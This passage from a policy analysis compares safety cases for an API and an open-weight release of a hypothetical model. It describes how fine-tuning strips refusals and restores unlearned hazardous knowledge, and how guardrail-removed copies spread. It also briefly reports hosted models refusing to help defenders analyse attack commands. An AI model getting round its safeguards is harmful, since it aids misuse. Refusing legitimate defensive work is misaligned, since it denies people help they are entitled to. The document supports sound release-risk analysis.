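Suppose the developer wants to offer M through an API with fine-tuning and also publish the weights. In both cases, it worries that a novice with $1,000 could get help with a biological weapon. As in the earlier example of a safeguards case, the novice needs about 200 useful answers.

As further evidence for the API, the developer pays a red team to misuse the whole service, including fine-tuning, with the provider's filters and monitoring switched on. The most successful member gets 20 useful answers before the provider closes the account.

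| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Verdict for the API | Verdict for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M refuses harmful requests | It refuses 98% in testing | A fine-tuned copy refuses 6% | Narrow it to customers who use the original | Narrow it to unmodified copies, which gives no protection against a downloader who fine-tunes |
| M lacks hazardous knowledge | Unlearning cut its score from 68% to 31% | Fine-tuning brought the score back to 63% | Drop it | Drop it |
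| A novice cannot get 200 useful answers from the service | The best red-team member got 20 | An attacker with many accounts, or with a method the red team missed | Accept it and state the doubt | It does not apply, because a downloader doesn't need the service |
| Nobody with the novice's budget can turn M into a serious threat | None yet | A fine-tuned copy has most of the knowledge and rarely refuses | Not needed while the service claim holds and the weights are secure | Unproven, so withhold the weights |

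#### The API

Given the first two rows, the developer has no useful argument about the tuned model itself, so it bases the argument for the API on the service instead. If each account yields 20 answers, a novice would need ten accounts to collect 200, and would have to pass the provider's identity check each time. That is a substantial obstacle, though an organised group might overcome it.

The developer can approve this release if it states the remaining doubt and sets a condition for stopping. For example, it could promise to suspend fine-tuning if anyone obtains more than 40 useful answers from one account. The developer also needs a separate argument that nobody will steal the weights.

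Even with the developer keeping the weights, the service claim would have failed if the red team had obtained 200 answers before the provider noticed. The developer could then have offered M without fine-tuning, provided the original model's refusals and the filters withstood attacks that used only prompts.

#### The open weights

A downloader can spend the same $500 once and then ask as many questions as they like. No provider counts the answers or closes the account, so the red team's result doesn't apply to this release. The developer can still say that the published version of M refuses 98% of harmful requests, but the novice can change the model.

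That leaves the claim that M could not become a serious threat within the novice's budget. The 63% score does not disprove this, but the developer bears the burden of proof and has no evidence for it. The developer should withhold the weights until it has measured M's worst-case capability, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

If M is well below the threshold for severe harm in the developer's tests, the developer could publish the weights on an inability argument, even though fine-tuning removes nearly all the refusals. If M is above the threshold, better refusals in the original model would not justify publishing the weights.

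#### The cost of being wrong

Even if both arguments were equally convincing, an error would cost more with open weights. Let p be the probability that the safety claim is false, h the expected harm per month if it is, and n the number of months that people can go on using the model. The expected harm is

p × h × n

Suppose the API provider discovers its mistake and withdraws M after one month, while downloaded copies stay useful for 24 months. With the same p and h, the open release has 24 times the expected harm. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of error for the API, it would have to reduce that chance to about 0.2% for the open release to keep expected harm the same. These figures are invented, and h would probably differ between the two releases, but irreversibility is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for an open release.

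### Credit for removable safeguards

M's refusals may still deserve some credit in an open release. Someone who misuses a model on impulse might give up after a refusal, even though a more determined person could remove the safeguard.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes this effect in a mathematical model of what society gains and loses from different kinds of release. The model assumes that sophisticated attackers can strip the safeguards and that only opportunistic misusers are deterred by them. Safeguards also obstruct legitimate work, particularly defensive security work. A developer should include them if the casual misuse and lasting harm they prevent outweigh the defensive work and other benefits they cost:

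δm + ρΔI > βfd + Δb

On the left, m is the harm from casual misuse, δ is the share of it that safeguards deter, ΔI is the lasting loss they avert, and ρ is a discount rate that converts this one-time loss into a yearly amount. On the right, d is the capability the model gives defenders, f is the share of it lost to safeguards, β is the harm that each unit of it prevents, and Δb is the loss of other benefits.

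Commey gives illustrative rather than measured values for most of these: m = 0.62, δ = 0.62, ρ = 0.35, ΔI = 0.14, f = 0.13, d = 1.5 and Δb = 0.06. If β is 1, the left side is about 0.43 and the right side about 0.26, so the safeguards are worth including.

The condition compares an open release that has safeguards with one that lacks them, not with keeping the weights private. A developer can therefore use it to justify including refusals in an open release of M, but not to justify the decision to release M's weights openly.

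#### What safeguards cost defenders

Commey gives a real example of safeguards obstructing defenders. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into parts of its systems. The company's response team wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused to analyse the real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran itself. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The refusals also came from hosted models, whose safeguards the team could not remove. A capable defender can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so those safeguards mainly hinder people without the skill or time to do so.

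#### Modified copies

The strongest argument against giving safeguards credit is that people share copies of the model with the refusals already removed. Any deterrence that depends on each misuser having to remove them may therefore disappear soon after release.

The pilot test of terrorist misuse mentioned earlier supports this. It covered nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two of the open-weight models were modified versions that third parties had built and posted on mainstream model-sharing sites. These two complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests, whereas 57% of answers across all 27 models were full refusals.

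Each request was a single question with no follow-up, so the ordinary models might have complied more often with a persistent user. Their compliance ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the purpose the user gave, which suggests that many safeguards deter even casual misusers less than a developer might hope. But two modified models are a small sample, and the compliance rates don't show whether their answers would work.

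Commey's condition shows how much spreading matters. With the values above, safeguards stop being worth their cost when δ falls below about 0.33. If they deter 62% of casual misuse at first, they reach this point once 46% of the people they would have deterred use a modified copy instead:

0.62 × (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.33

The model itself keeps δ fixed, but Commey lists the observed removal of guardrails among the events that should reopen a release decision.

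A model's size may slow the spread of modified copies. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it, so few casual misusers could run a modified copy at home. But someone with enough hardware could offer that copy as an online service, and others could then use it without the hardware.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* acknowledges that users can trivially disable filters supplied with an open-weight model, but still recommends them as protection against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as tools for companies building products.

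This seems right for common, limited harms, where stopping half the misusers prevents about half the harm. A developer could credit M's refusals with that reduction in a separate claim, with a date for checking whether modified copies have spread. The refusals should get almost no credit for preventing a biological weapon, because one success could be catastrophic and the attacker is likely to be motivated enough to look for a modified copy.

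### The case against restricting open weights

M's two releases ended differently because the provider could control the service. Some critics think this distinction gets too much attention. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open weights does not address the real problem, fine-tuning itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, and the ten examples that undid its refusals went through its API, so a ban on publishing weights would not have removed that weakness.

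Gomes also argues that restrictions can move risk instead of reducing it. People who cannot get a model openly may turn to foreign providers, smuggled processors or unapproved tools, making their activity harder for regulators to see. Countries without the hardware to train leading models would also become more dependent on those that have it. As an alternative, Gomes proposes building verification into AI processors so that authorities could check how people use the processors.

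The evidence for this displacement is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted processors, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but they don't measure what happens when a developer withholds weights. The hardware proposal would take years to have much effect, because existing processors would stay in use.

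#### Who gains from a release

Commey makes the displacement argument more precise. Withholding a model delays only people who can't get a good enough substitute, so if sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, the restriction can leave defenders at a disadvantage.

Let λ be the rate at which a group finds substitutes. The probability that it still has none after t years is

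exp(−λt)

With Commey's illustrative rates for obtaining a substitute, 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, 39% of those attackers and 50% of defenders would still have none after one year. Releasing the model would therefore add more to the defenders' expected capability, assuming that both groups find it equally useful. But casual misusers have almost no way of getting a substitute, so they would gain nearly the whole capability. Removable safeguards are supposed to deter this group, and modified copies make those safeguards much less effective.

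Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate open release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, and giving selected defenders early access before a public release was best in 31.3%. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 18.3%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities, and they change a lot with the ranges chosen for the assumptions; with wider ranges, developer control was best in 32.3%. Commey's decision model is useful for finding out what a release decision depends on, but it can't settle a particular case without measurements.

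It also shows when a delay is worthwhile. With the illustrative rates, selected defenders have about a 70% chance of putting protection in place within a one-year delay and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute. If defenders are slower and attackers much faster, the chance can fall to 11%. A developer that withholds M's weights for a year should therefore explain what defenders will do in that time.

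#### The answer to the argument

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, answer the general case for openness by pointing out that nobody can recall a released model. They propose basing a model's openness on its demonstrated safety, so that some models could be fully open and others restricted. They also warn against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence that open releases are safe, because models keep becoming more capable.

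Gomes is right that a fine-tuning API needs its own safety argument, and a law that regulated only open weights would miss cases like M's. But restricting weights can still be useful. M was equally easy to fine-tune in both releases, but through the API the provider could still limit what a customer got from the fine-tuned model. The argument against restricting weights is also weaker now that OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, since a provider can end that kind of access.

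A harder objection for Özcan and colleagues is that developers don't all follow the same rules. They note that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Withholding M would achieve less if an equally capable model were already available, but this is the marginal risk argument, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

### Official requirements

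#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only binding law among the official texts discussed here. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, describes one way to meet these duties.

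Measure 5.1 of the code requires a developer's safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and fine-tuning attacks are one of its two examples. The developer must take its release strategy into account, so a safeguard that is adequate behind an API may be inadequate for open weights. The code sets no numerical standard, so a fall in refusals to 6% would not automatically rule out an open release of M, but the developer would need another reason to consider the risk acceptable.

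Several other measures bear directly on M:

- The developer must leave a safety margin that allows for weak testing, later improvements in capability, and people disabling the safeguards.
- Its report to the regulator must compare the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. It therefore could not report only the 98% and 31% figures.
- The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the safety argument would stop holding, which is close to a list of unresolved defeaters.
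- Independent evaluators must normally get access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has taken steps to make it acceptable. These can include restricting the model or withdrawing it.

The code also requires developers to protect a model's weights from theft, unless the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. As open-weight models improve, this exception will cover more closed models. A developer offering M through an API might then not have to protect M's weights under the code, but the argument for the service would still depend on keeping them secure.

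Developers don't have to sign the code and can show by other appropriate means that they comply with the law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The law has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026.

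Gomes identifies a gap in these rules. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and removing refusals takes too little computing to qualify. For instance, the fine-tuning used against the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took about a millionth of the 10²⁵-operation threshold for systemic risk. Measure 5.1 partly fills the gap by making the original developer consider such changes before release, but it doesn't cover the person who later makes and shares the modified copy.

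#### The United States and the United Kingdom

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote its guidance for NIST, the US standards agency, which describes it as voluntary best practice. The guidance is a second public draft from January 2025, which Commey was still citing in 2026. It relied partly on an executive order that President Trump rescinded the same month, and the institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The guidance is a good checklist for reviewers, but they can't claim that the law requires developers to follow it.

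The guidance advises evaluators to fine-tune a model when measuring its abilities and to allow for attackers with more resources than the evaluators have. Red teams should try every level of access an attacker might have and find the lowest one at which an attack succeeds. For M, that means testing chat, the fine-tuning API and the weights separately. A developer should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, and should leave a larger margin of safety when the harm is more severe or less certain.

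The guidance also treats fine-tuning through an API as a decision that needs its own justification, since customers could teach the model dangerous tasks or weaken its refusals. It suggests offering a model through an API before releasing the weights. M's developer could follow this advice by opening the API first and using what it learns to decide whether to release the weights.

The UK AI Security Institute also gives non-binding advice. Its researchers consider filtering the training data and audits with full access to the model especially important for open-weight models. They call testing the worst case after adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before an open release, and they list keeping a high-risk model's weights private as a strong defence. These are best guesses, and the support for filtering relies partly on *Deep Ignorance*, a study the institute helped conduct. Even so, the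 advice fits the evidence well. M's developer has relied on safeguards added after training and has not yet done the worst-case test.

#### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises research for governments and creates no duties. According to Gomes, its second key update found that sophisticated attackers can get around current safeguards and that developers increasingly combine several layers of protection. These findings support the kind of argument M's developer made for the API but are less helpful in arguing for an open release.

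### Company frameworks

The same update found that the number of companies with published safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025. The frameworks set out when a company will test a model more thoroughly, add protections or hold back a release. They are mostly the companies' own promises, although developers that sign the EU code also commit to having a framework and giving the regulator access to it.

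The leading developers address fine-tuning in different ways:

| Developer | What bears on fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | As a model reaches set levels of ability, it must have stronger evaluations, deployment safeguards and protection for its weights |
| OpenAI | Thresholds for severe risk, which it applied to gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind | Security for the weights, because access to them allows the removal of most safeguards |
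| Meta | Attackers who continue training the model, for both open weights and fine-tuning APIs |

The description of Anthropic's policy comes from Commey, who reviewed company documents up to July 24, 2026. Companies revise these policies often, so a safety case should name the version it relies on.

Commey argues that a threshold based only on ability is incomplete, because two equally capable models may warrant different kinds of release. M's case shows that the same can be true of a single model. A framework that put M below a danger threshold because of its 31% score would miss the ability that fine-tuning restored, and one based only on the 63% score might rule out an API whose other protections worked. Meta's approach, which assumes a different attacker for each type of release, is closer to what M's developer needs.

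A company also has to act on its framework. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Meta had published its most advanced models' weights without publishing an assessment against its own framework, though the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. They also found that the French developer Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but had done no further capability testing. A reviewer should ask for the completed assessment of the model, including the fine-tuning results, because a general policy is not evidence that a particular release is safe.
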